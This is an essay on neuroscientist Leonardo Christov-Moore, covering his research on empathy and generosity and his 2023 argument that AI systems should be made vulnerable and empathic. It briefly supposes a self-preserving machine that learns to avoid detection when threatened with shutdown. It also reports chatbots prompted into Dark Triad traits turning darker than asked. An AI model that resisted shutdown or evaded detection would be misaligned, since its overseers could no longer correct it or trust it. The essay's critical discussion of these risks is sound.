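# Leonardo Christov-Moore: from the neuroscience of empathy to artificial empathy

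## Education, research posts and the ideas he was trained in

Leonardo Christov-Moore is a neuroscientist of empathy who studies how people come to share one another's feelings and whether doing so makes them more generous. He works at the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies in Santa Monica, California, after a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and a research post at the University of Southern California (USC). He has also written about artificial intelligence since at least January 2022, when he and his colleagues posted a preprint, followed by an essay in *Science Robotics* in 2023. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that current AI systems have no motive of their own to protect anyone's well-being, and that machines that could be damaged and die might acquire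 one. Much of the reasoning behind this engineering claim comes from the study of brains and bodies, in which he was trained.

### Duke and UCLA

Most of the firm dates in his early career come from the vita in his doctoral dissertation, *Prosocial Decision Making* (Christov-Moore, 2015). The vita lists a bachelor's degree in psychology from Duke University in 2007, with a certificate in neuroscience and a minor in philosophy. He credits a neurobiology class taught by William Hall with making him want to be a neuroscientist. His first research job was as an undergraduate assistant in Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory at Duke, where Sidarta Ribeiro took him on. In 2007 the laboratory published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on how the hippocampus, better known for its role in memory, processes information from touch. Christov-Moore was the fourth of seven authors.

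His vita lists nothing between the Duke degree and a neuroimaging training fellowship in 2010, and it omits the year he entered UCLA. In 2011 he won a Graduate Research Fellowship from the National Science Foundation. That year he also presented work on autism with Susan Bookheimer, who became his co-advisor. They had found that connectivity between brain regions changed less in autistic participants than in others when an artificial language contained rhythmic and statistical cues.

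Marco Iacoboni, who studies imitation and empathy, was his advisor and chaired his committee. Christov-Moore counts their weekly debates over theory among the best experiences of his graduate years, and he thanks Bookheimer for backing the pilot study that led to his thesis. Martin Monti, another UCLA neuroscientist, also sat on the committee. Christov-Moore received his doctorate from UCLA in 2015. For his dissertation, he used brain scans, magnetic stimulation and a game with real money to test whether people who share more in others' states also give more away.

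### Empathy, mirror neurons and resonance

Researchers commonly divide empathy into two kinds. Affective empathy is sharing what another person feels, as when it is unpleasant to see a needle go into someone's hand. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels, believes or intends, which does not require sharing the feeling. A poker player, for example, can recognize an opponent's fear and stay calm.

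Sharing a feeling does not guarantee kindness. *Predicting Empathy From Resting State Brain Connectivity* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2020) used a questionnaire with separate scales for empathic concern, meaning sympathy for people in distress, and personal distress, meaning how unpleasant one finds their distress. Someone who scores high on personal distress might help, or might just leave the room. Any theory that shared feeling leads to generosity has to explain why people so often help instead of leaving.

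A discovery in monkeys gave Iacoboni's field much of its momentum. In 1992 Giuseppe di Pellegrino and colleagues in Parma, Italy, reported cells in the frontal lobe that responded both when a monkey performed an action, such as grasping an object, and when it watched an experimenter do the same. Neuroscientists call these cells mirror neurons and have since found them in the parietal lobe too. The discovery suggested a mechanism for understanding others, in which the observer's brain runs a version of the action being watched.

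Researchers disagree about how far the finding applies to people. Surgeons seldom have reason to put electrodes into a human brain, so the human evidence is mostly indirect, and Christov-Moore reviews two kinds. Brain scans show that performing an action and watching it engage overlapping areas of the premotor and parietal cortex. When researchers apply magnetic pulses to the motor cortex of someone watching an action, they find that the cortex is more excitable than usual, specifically for the muscles the action would use.

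Neither result settles the matter. A scanner averages over very large numbers of neurons, so two separate but neighbouring populations, one for doing and one for seeing, could produce the same overlap as true mirror neurons. The pulses give a more specific result, but they show only that the motor system tracks what the observer sees. They don't show whether this helps the observer understand the action or merely accompanies an understanding reached by other means, and they are even further from showing whether it makes anyone care. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing the subject in *Episode 23* of the Mindscape Podcast, reasonably called the supposed role of mirror neurons in empathy controversial.

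Christov-Moore's own work doesn't depend on the strong version of the theory. Frith and Singer (2008), in *The role of social cognition in decision making*, distinguish a mirror system for actions, empathy for emotions and sensations, and "theory of mind" for beliefs and wishes. They conclude that in all three cases people understand others using the brain networks that process their own states. Because this claim is about networks, it could hold even if mirror neurons proved rare or unimportant in humans.

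Christov-Moore calls the wider phenomenon self-other resonance, the tendency for one's own feelings, sensations and movements to follow those one observes in others. Older accounts of affective empathy covered only pain, emotion and bodily states such as nausea. He adds imitation because one person's state comes to depend on another's both when people unthinkingly mimic a gesture and when they wince at someone else's injury. The supporting studies find overlap between the brain regions involved in observing a state and those involved in experiencing it. Watching emotional faces activates the anterior insula and the amygdala, which are involved in emotion, and watching others in pain activates parts of the system that handles one's own pain.

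He argues that resonance is the default, and that people don't copy every gesture or feel every stranger's pain because the brain continually suppresses it, more for an enemy than for a friend. He assigns this top-down control to regions including the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Some patients with damage there imitate other people compulsively, as one would expect if this control had failed. But those cases concern imitation, and it is an inference that the same control also restrains the sharing of pain and emotion. His stimulation experiments at UCLA were partly an attempt to test something close to that inference.

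On this view, affective and cognitive empathy are harder to separate. He and Iacoboni argued this in a 2014 *Boston Review* piece with the phrase "cannot be cleanly separated" in its title. By 2020, Christov-Moore and colleagues were describing resonance and control as clusters within one system. Bodily and emotional responses inform people's judgements about what others think, while the control regions adjust how strongly people respond. Affective and cognitive empathy remain useful names for what a person does, but they may not correspond to two separate parts of the brain.

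### USC and the idea of homeostasis

The dates of his posts after the doctorate are unclear. An undated profile on a scientific publisher's network lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at USC's Brain and Creativity Institute. He was there by February 2020, when the paper on resting brain connectivity gave a USC email address for him, but neither document shows when the post began or ended. A second undated profile places him at UCLA's Brain Research Institute with no job title. He may have held a postdoctoral post at UCLA before moving to USC, or just kept an affiliation there.

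The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio is based at the Brain and Creativity Institute, and his theory of feeling is the other half of what Christov-Moore later brought to AI. The theory starts from homeostasis, the process of keeping internal conditions such as temperature, water and energy within the range needed for survival. A body that loses too much water will fail, but a person feels thirsty and drinks long before that happens.

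Damasio thinks the rest of the mind is built on such feelings. His somatic marker hypothesis, as summarised in *Human self and Neurosurgery* (2025), is that emotional feelings are shaped by the brain's representation of how the body responds to something that matters. He extends the idea to consciousness. According to *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026), he begins with a "proto-self", a constantly changing set of neural maps of the organism's internal condition. Core consciousness arises when the organism continuously combines those maps with what it is sensing and doing, and abstract reasoning alone would not produce it.

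This idea fits rather well with resonance. If a feeling is the brain's reading of its own body, then sharing someone's pain means using the same system on that person's behalf, and a creature with no body to regulate would have no means of sharing it. Anatomy gives the link modest support. The anterior insula is involved in both somatic markers and responses to other people's emotions, but one region can take part in two different processes.

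Damasio is a co-author of the 2025 paper on embodiment, in which Christov-Moore and colleagues define homeostasis in terms that can apply to a machine. They describe it as a state in which an agent actively maintains its own working parts and minimizes the chance of ending up in a condition from which it cannot recover. This definition leaves out temperature, thirst and feeling.

### The Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies

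The 2025 paper is also the clearest evidence of his move to Santa Monica, as it lists the institute as his affiliation and gives an institute email address for correspondence. He therefore arrived after February 2020 and no later than 2025. He had probably arrived by October 2024, because a paper from that month, on which he is first author, lists the institute first among the affiliations. The exact year and his current job title are uncertain.

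Nicco Reggente, a neuroscientist, co-founded the institute and is a principal investigator there. Neurotree's *Nicco R. Reggente, Ph.D*, an entry in an online genealogy of scientists, dates his affiliation from 2019 and describes his aim as personalised neurotechnology, which would use brain measurements to help people reach mental states they want. Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Accelerating Meditation Using Mixed Reality and Neurofeedback* describes one of the institute's projects, a system that records a meditator's brain activity, learns which patterns go with the states the meditator calls deep, and then uses sound and images to guide the person back to them. The foundation began funding the project in 2020. Reggente was affiliated with the foundation from 2014 to 2021, according to Neurotree.

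*Are Robots Sociopaths?*, a preprint from January 2022, is the only publication on the foundation's page for this meditation project, though oddly it is about AI. Christov-Moore is first author, and his co-authors include Reggente, Iacoboni and Pamela Douglas. The preprint does not establish that he had joined the institute by then, but it shows how much of his AI work depends on friendships he made at UCLA. Douglas was a fellow graduate student whom he thanks warmly in his dissertation. Reggente was at UCLA from 2011 to 2018 and took his doctorate partly under Monti, who had sat on Christov-Moore's committee. Douglas, Reggente and Iacoboni also worked with him on the 2020 study of resting brain connectivity, when he was at USC. Iacoboni was still a co-author in 2026, on a study of meditation.

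### Chills and self-transcendence

Outside AI, his main published research at the institute is on aesthetic chills, the pleasurable shivers and goosebumps that music or a speech can cause. He and his colleagues think these chills accompany self-transcendence, a state in which the boundary of the self seems to blur and people feel connected to others and moved to live better.

Christov-Moore, Schoeller and colleagues (2024), in *Self-transcendence accompanies aesthetic chills*, tested the link in 2,937 residents of Southern California. Each person watched or listened to one of 40 recordings, chosen because they tend to produce chills, and then filled in questionnaires. About half (1,507) reported chills. They averaged 55 on a 100-point scale of ego-dissolution, the sense that the self is dissolving, while everyone else averaged 18. Among those who had chills, stronger chills were associated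 with more self-transcendence, even after the team controlled for personality, demographics and the recording.

The gap is large, but the data are all self-reports from a single sitting, and the design cannot show which experience came first. The team guesses that chills are a sign of intense self-transcendence, not a cause of it.

A later experiment came closer to testing cause. In *Using chills-inducing music to augment self-transcendence, emotional breakthrough, and psychological insight*, Christov-Moore, Schoeller and colleagues (2026) had 398 people listen online to one of two guided meditations, with or without chills-inducing music underneath. One was a loving-kindness meditation, in which listeners extend compassion from themselves to loved ones and finally to all living beings. The other was a mindfulness exercise that did not mention kindness. Music raised the share of people reporting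 chills from about 19% to 31% in the mindfulness exercise, and from 21% to 35% in the loving-kindness one. Its direct effects on self-transcendence were small, accounting for around 1% of the variation in ego-dissolution and in connectedness to the wider world. Participants picked one of four surveys whose titles differed only by number, so the allocation was looser than "randomized" in the abstract implies.

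For a researcher of empathy, the most interesting outcome is connectedness to other people, which increased with loving-kindness meditation but not with the music or with having chills. So a dissolving sense of self and a feeling of closeness to others did not always occur together here, although Christov-Moore and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that the combination makes people more inclined to help others. Neither chills study measured whether participants then helped anyone. His experiments at UCLA had measured this by giving people money and letting them choose whether to keep it.

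## The UCLA experiments on empathy and generosity

At UCLA, Christov-Moore tested the idea that people share because they resonate with others, and that they would share more without top-down control from certain brain regions. Christov-Moore reasons that if this control restrains resonance, it should also restrain generosity.

This predicts that people whose brains respond more strongly to others' pain will give more away, and that either exercising resonance or disrupting the control regions will make people more generous.

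To measure generosity, he used a version of the Dictator Game in which each participant divided $10 with each of 24 people, who could not refuse. For each recipient, the screen showed a neutral face, a name and a yearly income, which was either low ($18,000 to $30,000) or high ($70,000 to $200,000). Twelve of the profiles represented real people in Los Angeles, and the researchers paid out three randomly chosen divisions. Participants knew this. They played alone in a closed room under an ID number, and someone who never met them scored their answers.

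These precautions remove most selfish reasons for giving, such as wanting to look kind, but they don't isolate empathy. Someone might split the money evenly because they were raised to think that's fair.

### What the brain scans predicted

In *Self-Other Resonance, Its Control and Prosocial Inclinations* (2016), Christov-Moore and Iacoboni scanned 20 people during two tasks. In one, participants watched videos of a needle piercing a hand, a cotton bud touching it, or the hand alone. In the other, they looked at photographs of angry, fearful, happy and sad faces, and imitated some of them. Participants played the Dictator Game outside the scanner to keep it anonymous. On average, they gave $6.18 to low-income players and $2.63 to high-income ones.

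People who gave more showed stronger responses to the needle in regions that handle touch and pain in one's own body, including the somatosensory cortex and the posterior insula. Those who gave more to low-income players also had a more active amygdala when they imitated faces. People with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the side of the forehead, during the needle videos gave less overall, and those with more activity there during imitation gave less to high-income players.

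The researchers also measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. People tended to give less when imitation strengthened the link between the left amygdala and the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps to regulate emotion. The researchers found nothing when they did the same kind of analysis for the needle videos. In Neuroscience News' *Are We Hard Wired for Altruism?*, Christov-Moore summed up the study as a "neural Golden Rule", meaning that people who share others' states more are more inclined to treat them as they would themselves.

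The pattern fits the hypothesis well, but perhaps too easily, because the researchers took a positive correlation as a sign of resonance and a negative one as a sign of control. They had named the main control regions in advance, so the reasoning isn't circular, but the prefrontal cortex is involved in many things besides restraining empathy. Of the 23 correlation peaks they list, they mark seven as having an unclear relation to the theory and none as contradicting it.

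Christov-Moore and Iacoboni consider whether attention could explain the link between the scans and the giving, since an attentive person might respond more strongly to the videos and also think harder about the recipients. They find this unlikely because it wouldn't explain why more generous participants had less activity in control regions, or why they gave more to people who didn't need the money. Income could also explain the link. Participants' household incomes correlated at 0.42 with their offers to the poor and 0.36 with their offers to the rich. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but a sample of 20 can easily miss a real relationship of that size.

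People whose questionnaire answers showed more sympathy for others in distress gave somewhat more to low-income players. Those who found others' distress more unpleasant gave more to high-income players, and this relationship was much stronger. It is unclear why a wealthy stranger with a neutral expression would arouse much distress. A separate questionnaire about everyday altruism did not predict offers.

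In *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others*, Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni (2017) tested whether resonance also makes people reluctant to do harm. They showed the needle videos to 19 people in a scanner and gave them moral dilemmas at least a month later. In one dilemma, townspeople are hiding from murderous soldiers, a baby is about to cry, and participants must judge whether it is acceptable to smother the baby. A second version has the same wording, except that the soldiers would only force the townspeople into hard labour.

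Someone who refuses in both versions is presumably averse to causing harm as such, while someone who refuses only in the second is weighing outcomes. The team used ten such pairs to calculate two scores for each person:

- Outcome score: *U* = P(refuse when little is at stake) − P(refuse when lives are at stake)
- Harm-aversion score: *D* = P(refuse when lives are at stake) ÷ (1 − *U*)

People with higher harm-aversion scores had shown more activity during the needle videos in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in making and observing movements. The anterior insula and anterior cingulate, which are more closely tied to the unpleasantness of pain, responded to the videos but did not predict harm aversion. No region's activity predicted the outcome score. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that people who simulate another's injury more vividly in their own sensory and motor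 systems are less willing to inflict one. They acknowledge that the sample was small and that they did not ask participants what they felt during the videos, so the activity could reflect participants' concern for themselves.

The paper also reports a puzzling average outcome score of −0.41. By its formula, this score means that participants refused to do harm more often when it would save lives than when it would achieve very little, which would be bizarre. The minus sign may be a harmless misprint, but if the team coded the answers the wrong way round, the harm-aversion score and the main finding would be wrong too. Someone should check the original data before relying on this study.

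By 2020, Christov-Moore was asking whether the balance between resonance and control is a stable trait, visible even when a person is at rest. Christov-Moore and colleagues took six-minute brain scans of 58 people who were looking at a cross and letting their minds wander. They selected 34 regions associated with resonance and 22 associated with control, and measured how closely activity in each region tracked activity in every other. They used the resulting 1,540 connections per person to predict scores for empathic concern on a questionnaire.

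With so many connections and so few people, an ordinary regression could fit the scores perfectly by chance. The team therefore used LASSO, a form of regression that discards most of its predictors, and tested it by repeatedly setting aside ten participants, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the scores of those ten. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.22, so the connections accounted for about 5% of the variation in empathic concern. Connections within the network for bodily sensation and movement predicted the scores better, with a correlation of 0.37, or about 14% of the variation, while networks assembled at random did not predict them.

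The result for resonance and control only just passed a one-tailed test (p = .0475). The team had also used data from all 58 people to decide how many connections LASSO should discard, which can make predictions look better than they are. A bigger limitation for the theory is that the method can't show whether strong or weak connections go with more concern, so the finding is compatible with control regions either restraining or supporting empathy. The study also predicted what people said about themselves and didn't observe whether they helped anyone.

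### Trying to make people more generous

Correlations can't show that resonance causes giving, so Christov-Moore tried to increase resonance. Eighteen people spent about 12 minutes on three exercises alongside a research assistant. They followed the gaze of faces that then looked happy or sad, copied videos of a hand squeezing a balloon, and imitated emotional expressions. Another 16 people did similar exercises with arrows and verbal instructions in place of the faces and hands. Everyone then played the Dictator Game.

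The exercises had no significant overall effect (p = .934). The group that practised resonance gave more to low-income players than the comparison group did ($5.40 against $4.33) but less to high-income players ($1.37 against $2.30). This difference in pattern was barely significant (p = .045), and the theory had predicted larger offers to both kinds of player. Christov-Moore reasonably suggests that the exercises were too short, that participants needed a live person to imitate, and that the sample was too small. The estimates were so uncertain that the exercises could have raised or lowered giving by a dollar or more without the experiment detecting it.

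The other approach was to weaken control. In *Increasing generosity by disrupting prefrontal cortex*, Christov-Moore, Sugiyama and colleagues (2017) used theta-burst stimulation, in which a coil held against the head delivers 600 magnetic pulses in 40 seconds and dampens activity in the cortex beneath it for up to an hour. They randomly assigned 58 people to three groups. One received pulses to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and another to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline of the brain. The third received them to an area at the back of the brain that processes visual motion, which should not affect generosity.

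The researchers did not choose the prefrontal targets from a general map of the brain. They aimed at the points where activity in the 2016 study had best predicted a tendency to give less to the rich than to the poor. Five to seven minutes after stimulation, participants played the Dictator Game. Christov-Moore reports the average offers:

| Area disrupted | Participants | Offer to low-income players | Offer to high-income players |
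|---|---|---|---|
| Visual area (comparison) | 20 | $5.29 | $1.22 |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | 19 | $6.88 | $1.98 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 19 | $5.85 | $3.00 |

Disrupting the dorsolateral area more than doubled offers to the rich, while disrupting the dorsomedial area mainly raised offers to the poor. The researchers therefore propose that the dorsolateral area exerts "contextual" control, which holds back giving when the recipient doesn't seem to need it, and that the dorsomedial area exerts "tonic" control, which holds back giving to everyone.

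The overall difference between the groups was not significant (p = .08), although the groups did differ in how they treated rich and poor (p = .022). Follow-up tests gave strong evidence for the dorsolateral effect on offers to the rich (p = .003) and much weaker evidence for the dorsomedial effect on offers to the poor (p = .036). Both tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only increases. A two-tailed test would put the dorsomedial result at about p = .07. The proposal of a separate "tonic" control therefore depends on a result that could well be due to chance.

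Live Science's *Your Giving Brain* and Medical News Today both reported that generosity increased by about 50%, but the averages in the dissertation work out to an increase of about 36% for each prefrontal site.

### Was empathy being held back?

*Increasing generosity by disrupting prefrontal cortex* concludes that people lean towards sharing when control is weakened. Christov-Moore went further in a statement that Live Science quoted: "Knocking out these areas appears to free your ability to feel for others." The experiment measured giving after stimulation, but not whether participants felt or resonated more. To test his claim, the team would have needed to show the needle videos again after the pulses and check whether the people whose responses grew were also the ones who gave more.

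The data they did collect offer little support for a link with empathy. Empathy questionnaire scores had no significant effect on offers in the stimulation experiment, and neither did sex. Christov-Moore had found signs of stronger top-down control in men's brains than in women's when he pooled the scans of 78 participants, so men should have given less if control restrains giving. These are weak tests, however, with fewer than 60 people.

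One rival explanation is that the stimulation merely confused people. When Scientific American raised this in *It Takes Effort to be Selfish*, Christov-Moore replied that there had been no obvious side effects and asked, "why would making you confused make you less selfish?" Confusion could have that effect if it led people to answer at random. Participants chose a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10, so random answers would average $5, while the comparison group gave the rich only $1.22. Random answers would therefore raise offers to the rich and leave offers to the poor about the same, which is roughly what happened after dorsolateral stimulation.

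But nearly half of the answers would have had to be random to produce the whole effect, and that seems like a lot for people who showed no sign of confusion. Random answers also wouldn't explain the dorsomedial result, where offers to the poor moved further above $5.

A subtler version of this objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that participants may have stopped taking income into account without feeling any more for the recipients. Christov-Moore came close to this reading when he told Medical News Today that participants "temporarily lost the ability for social judgments to affect their behavior". If people normally start from a roughly even split and then reduce their offers to the rich, losing the second step would raise those offers. The even split could equally come from empathy or a habit of fairness.

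An older experiment seems to point the opposite way. In *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006) studied 52 people in Zurich who played the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide 20 Swiss francs, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing, so people who turn down a mean offer are paying to punish it. After sham stimulation, participants accepted the lowest offer, 4 francs, only 9.3% of the time. After disruption of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, they accepted it 44.7% of the time, though they still judged it very unfair. The researchers concluded that this region helps people resist self-interest, which is nearly the reverse of Christov-Moore's view.

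Christov-Moore suggested to Scientific American that the participants may instead have been acting generously, since accepting a bad offer also gives the other player 16 francs. But in some rounds of the Zurich experiment, a computer picked the division at random, and stimulation had no significant effect. A generous person would still have had a reason to accept low offers in these rounds, and arguably a better one, because the partner was not to blame. This evidence isn't decisive, because participants already accepted the lowest computer-generated offer about two-thirds of the time, which left less room for an increase. Even so, Knoch and colleagues have the more natural explanation of the data.

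The two experiments need not conflict if the right dorsolateral region helps people act on whichever social rule fits the situation. In Zurich the rule was to refuse an insulting offer, and in Los Angeles it was to give less to people who have plenty. Disrupting the region would make people less likely to follow either rule, so they would look greedier in the Zurich game and kinder in the Los Angeles one. If so, neither result would show whether people are selfish or generous by nature.

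Even this may be too simple. *Empathy Moderates the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports an experiment on costly punishment in which stimulating the right dorsolateral area made people punish unfair divisions slightly more, once the analysis took their empathy scores into account. Results for moral dilemmas also conflict. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review, describes one experiment in which stimulating this area made people more willing to harm one person to save many, and another in which it made them less willing.

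Zinchenko, Savelo and Klucharev (2021), in *Role of the prefrontal cortex in prosocial and self-maximization motivations*, tested the two views against each other. They stimulated either the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex or, for comparison, a visual area in 46 people, who then played the Dictator Game and a "generosity game". In the generosity game, a participant always received 6 units and chose only how much the other person would get, so giving cost nothing. If the prefrontal region restrains a generous impulse, disrupting it should raise giving in both games. If it restrains selfishness, disrupting it should reduce giving in the Dictator Game and make no difference in the generosity game.

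Neither prediction was fully correct. Average giving in the Dictator Game rose from 4.63 to 4.99 units, a much smaller effect than Christov-Moore's but in the same direction. Giving in the generosity game did not change significantly (7.55 against 7.31). Zinchenko argues in Medical Xpress (2021) that the region matters only when self-interest and concern for others conflict, which they don't in free giving. That would be consistent with the idea of a restrained generous impulse, but the same result would appear if stimulation made people care less about keeping money and no more about others.

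The replication is also less secure than a p-value below .0001 would normally imply. The size of the test statistic is consistent with around 6,000 separate decisions per group, so the analysis seems to have treated each decision as independent evidence. But each group had only 23 people, and decisions by the same person are not independent. The stimulation target is uncertain too. Zinchenko and colleagues say they based it on Christov-Moore's, but they list his three coordinates in a different order. Unless this is a misprint, they stimulated a point about two centimetres from his.

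All of these studies concern control. In *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, Lönnqvist and Walkowitz (2019) reported the largest test of the claim that empathy itself makes people generous. They asked 474 people in Cologne to divide €10 with a stranger, either evenly or by keeping €8. Beforehand, half wrote three sentences about how the stranger might feel and how the decision would affect that person. The others wrote about the previous day's weather.

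Those who had imagined the stranger's feelings reported more empathy, averaging 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.2 for the others. They were not significantly more generous, with 37% choosing the even split compared with 31% of the others (p = .147). The experiment had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology, so this kind of empathy is unlikely to have more than a small influence on giving.

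Christov-Moore could fairly object that the experiment barely evoked resonance. Writing about an anonymous person's feelings is closer to cognitive empathy than to wincing at a needle, and even the more empathetic group scored below the middle of the scale. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz add that participants may have reported empathy because they guessed the researchers wanted it. They also can't rule out a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the typical size, they would have needed 1,076 people, almost ten times as many as played the Dictator Game in the three UCLA experiments combined.

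## The 2023 essay on artificial empathy and how he came to write it

In July 2023, Christov-Moore and nine co-authors argued in *Science Robotics* that robots need empathy, and that they can fully have it only if they are vulnerable. He doesn't seem to have explained in an interview how he moved from studying brains to writing about robots, so one can only infer this from his publications and co-authors.

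### A dispute about empathy and a proposal for robots

In *Against Empathy*, the lead essay of a 2014 forum in *Boston Review*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that affective empathy is a poor guide for anyone who wants to do good. He treated cognitive empathy as a separate ability that depends on different brain processes, so that a person can have a lot of one and little of the other. Christov-Moore and Iacoboni replied that the two cannot be cleanly separated.

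The disagreement matters because Bloom wants people to rely on understanding and concern instead of shared feeling. If the two kinds of empathy are entangled, people can't give up one without affecting the other. Bloom was not persuaded, and Boston Review titled his final response "Understanding Does Not Require Feeling".

Bloom was writing about people, but an engineer could infer from his argument that if understanding doesn't require feeling, a machine might understand people and treat them well without feeling anything. In his later essay, Christov-Moore in effect denies that such a machine would be safe.

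Christov-Moore's colleagues at USC had also begun to apply Damasio's ideas to machines. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio observed that researchers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They proposed that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own goal of preserving itself, as living things do through homeostasis. The "soft robotics" in the title means building robots from flexible materials.

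Margaret Crable's USC article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes how this might work in software. Developers would have the machine treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance. Undesired actions would upset the balance and good ones would steady it. Damasio has since received a US patent for the idea.

A weakness of this version is that lying does not in itself stop a machine from working, whereas a flat battery stops a robot even if nobody has programmed it to care. If developers decide that lying will lower the machine's "health", they have written an ordinary penalty with a different name, and the goals are still the developers' own.

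Real self-preservation avoids that problem but gives the machine no reason to protect anyone else. Something has to connect its own condition to other people's, and Christov-Moore thought resonance made that connection in humans. This idea was probably his contribution to the collaboration.

The title of his 2022 preprint already included the comparison with sociopaths. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) published the argument as *Preventing antisocial robots*. His co-authors included his UCLA friends Iacoboni, Reggente and Douglas, as well as Damasio, Man and the psychologist Jonas Kaplan from the USC circle. The others were Anthony Vaccaro, Brock Pluimer and Felix Schoeller, his collaborator on the chills studies.

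The essay has ten authors, so it is hard to tell how much of the argument began with him. Crable gives much the same reasoning but credits Damasio and never mentions Christov-Moore.

### The argument

Christov-Moore and colleagues expect that as AI grows more powerful, machines will be in a position to make harmful decisions that nobody can undo. They conclude that developers must equip these machines with empathy.

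In Crable's article, Kaplan argues that rules aren't enough, because nobody can foresee every decision a flexible system will make, and a machine able to do useful things its makers didn't anticipate can also do harmful ones. Crable gives the example of a program for scheduling surgery that starts to favour patients with better insurance over those who are sicker.

Next, Christov-Moore and colleagues object to the "cognitive or performative" kinds of empathy that engineers have tried to build. A cognitive system infers what a person feels, and a performative one displays a suitable response. A chatbot does both when it identifies a message as being about a death and offers condolences. *Tool or Companion?*, an article on the psychological risks of chatbots, similarly describes their empathy as a simulation based on learned patterns of language, with no bodily emotion behind it.

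Christov-Moore and colleagues think leaving out affect in this way promotes sociopathic behaviour. A sociopath can also recognise grief and say the right thing, and may then use what he has learned to exploit the mourner.

Their complaint fits chatbots well, but not the whole field. According to *Artificial consciousness*, a review of work on ethical machines, the roboticist Minoru Asada proposed a robot with a model of the nervous system's response to pain and a simulated mirror neuron system, so that another's pain would set off something like pain in the robot. This design is meant to produce affective empathy, and it is close to what Christov-Moore and colleagues want.

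Their remedy is AI that is "artificially vulnerable" and "fully empathic". Damasio's theory of feeling links the two, because it holds that an agent has nothing to feel if nothing can damage it. An agent with a condition of its own to protect could learn to respond to damage in others as it does to damage in itself. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI must act as if harm and benefit to others "are occurring to itself".

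None of this obviously requires suffering. A robot could detect a torn joint, stop what it was doing and seek repairs without feeling pain. Vulnerability here means that the robot can be damaged, which doesn't by itself mean that it can suffer. Someone who accepts Damasio's theory may doubt that a robot could be vulnerable for long without suffering, but that is a separate claim.

The abstract's most ambitious claim is that vulnerability is "necessary". Showing this would require ruling out every other way of making a machine behave well, including better training and closer supervision. The essay relies mainly on its comparison with sociopaths to do so.

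### Are machines like sociopaths?

In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, the legal scholar Elina Nerantzi (2025) examines the comparison in detail. (Many writers, including Bloom, treat "psychopath" and "sociopath" as synonyms.) Nerantzi compares AI agents to high-functioning psychopaths, who lack remorse but plan carefully and control their impulses. In her view, both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and both are good at finding the means to an end.

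She also thinks the likeness has limits. A psychopath is conscious, can feel pain and could in principle feel guilt. There isn't enough evidence that any AI system feels anything, so what is a disorder in a psychopath may be normal for a machine.

Some of the evidence about human psychopaths supports the argument Christov-Moore and colleagues made in 2023. Nerantzi cites a 2016 study which found that psychopaths tolerate more pain than other people, and that this insensitivity went with indifference to the pain of others. Bloom reports that psychopaths have dulled emotions of almost every kind, and uses this to question whether a lack of empathy is their central problem. But this general dullness also fits the 2023 argument. If people who feel little on their own behalf also feel little for others, it makes sense to begin by giving a machine something of its own to lose.

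Bloom's other evidence is less convenient. A review by the psychologist Jennifer Skeem and her colleagues found that the items for callousness and lack of empathy on the standard psychopathy test are weak predictors of violence and crime. The test predicts them mainly because it also counts past bad behaviour and poor impulse control. A meta-analysis found that empathy accounts for only about 1% of the variation in aggression.

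Bloom also cites autistic people, who he says have little empathy of either kind yet show no tendency to exploit others. This example is disputable because other researchers think autistic people have trouble mainly with cognitive empathy, in which case their good conduct would count in favour of affective empathy.

So a lack of empathy seems to be a poor explanation of which people do harm. That weakens the inference to machines but doesn't rule it out, because nearly everyone in these studies had some feeling and some fear of consequences.

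A more serious difficulty is that a psychopath is dangerous partly because he wants things for himself, whereas on Nerantzi's account an AI agent selects actions to reach goals that others have set and that it cannot reconsider. Crable considers AI worse than human sociopaths, who at least fear repercussions, because it has no pain or fear of death to hold it back. But an agent with nothing to lose also has no interests of its own to protect.

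The proposal would change that. If developers made a machine that works to preserve itself but failed to make it share others' states, it would be much closer to a sociopath than a chatbot is. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown might only teach it to avoid detection, and an agent that treats damage as the worst outcome would have the same incentive even without a threat. Christov-Moore and colleagues therefore need the second step, sharing others' states, to work reliably, but the generosity experiments showed that this step has the weakest human evidence.

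Tests on chatbots are inconclusive. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student whom Kaplan advises, has been prompting them to adopt the "Dark Triad" traits of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Crable reports that the chatbots do so easily and often become darker than prompted, while strongly prosocial prompts leave them merely neutral.

This is worrying, but it doesn't show that missing affect was the cause. The chatbots presumably lacked affect under both kinds of prompt, so its absence can't explain why their behavior differed between the two. Affect might still have restrained them, but testing that would require a comparable system that had it.

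The sociopath is also an awkward figure for Christov-Moore in particular, given what he and Iacoboni wrote in 2014. Bloom uses the example of a person who reads others expertly but feels nothing for them to show that someone can have cognitive empathy without affective empathy.

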